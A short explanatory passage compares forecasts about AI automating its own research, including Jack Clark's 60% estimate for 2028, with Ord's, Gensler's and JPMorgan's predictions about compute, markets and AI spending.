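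There is no close historical comparison for the view that AI will automate its own research first, because no earlier technology did much of the work of inventing its successor. The nearest comparison is with earlier forecasts of human-level machines, such as Moravec's predicted date of 1986, and those failed. Forecasters now have direct measurements of how much research AI systems do, so the old failures should count for less. Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 is the boldest recent one.

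Several of these forecasts could all be right, because they concern different things. Gensler predicts a fall in share prices and a recession, while Ord predicts slower progress. Neoclouds could fail in 2027 while surviving companies automate more of their research. Ord's group and Clark's do disagree about whether the compute slowdown or automated research will come first. Clark's date is close to the year when JPMorgan expects AI spending to level off, so an error of a year or two in either forecast would reverse the order.
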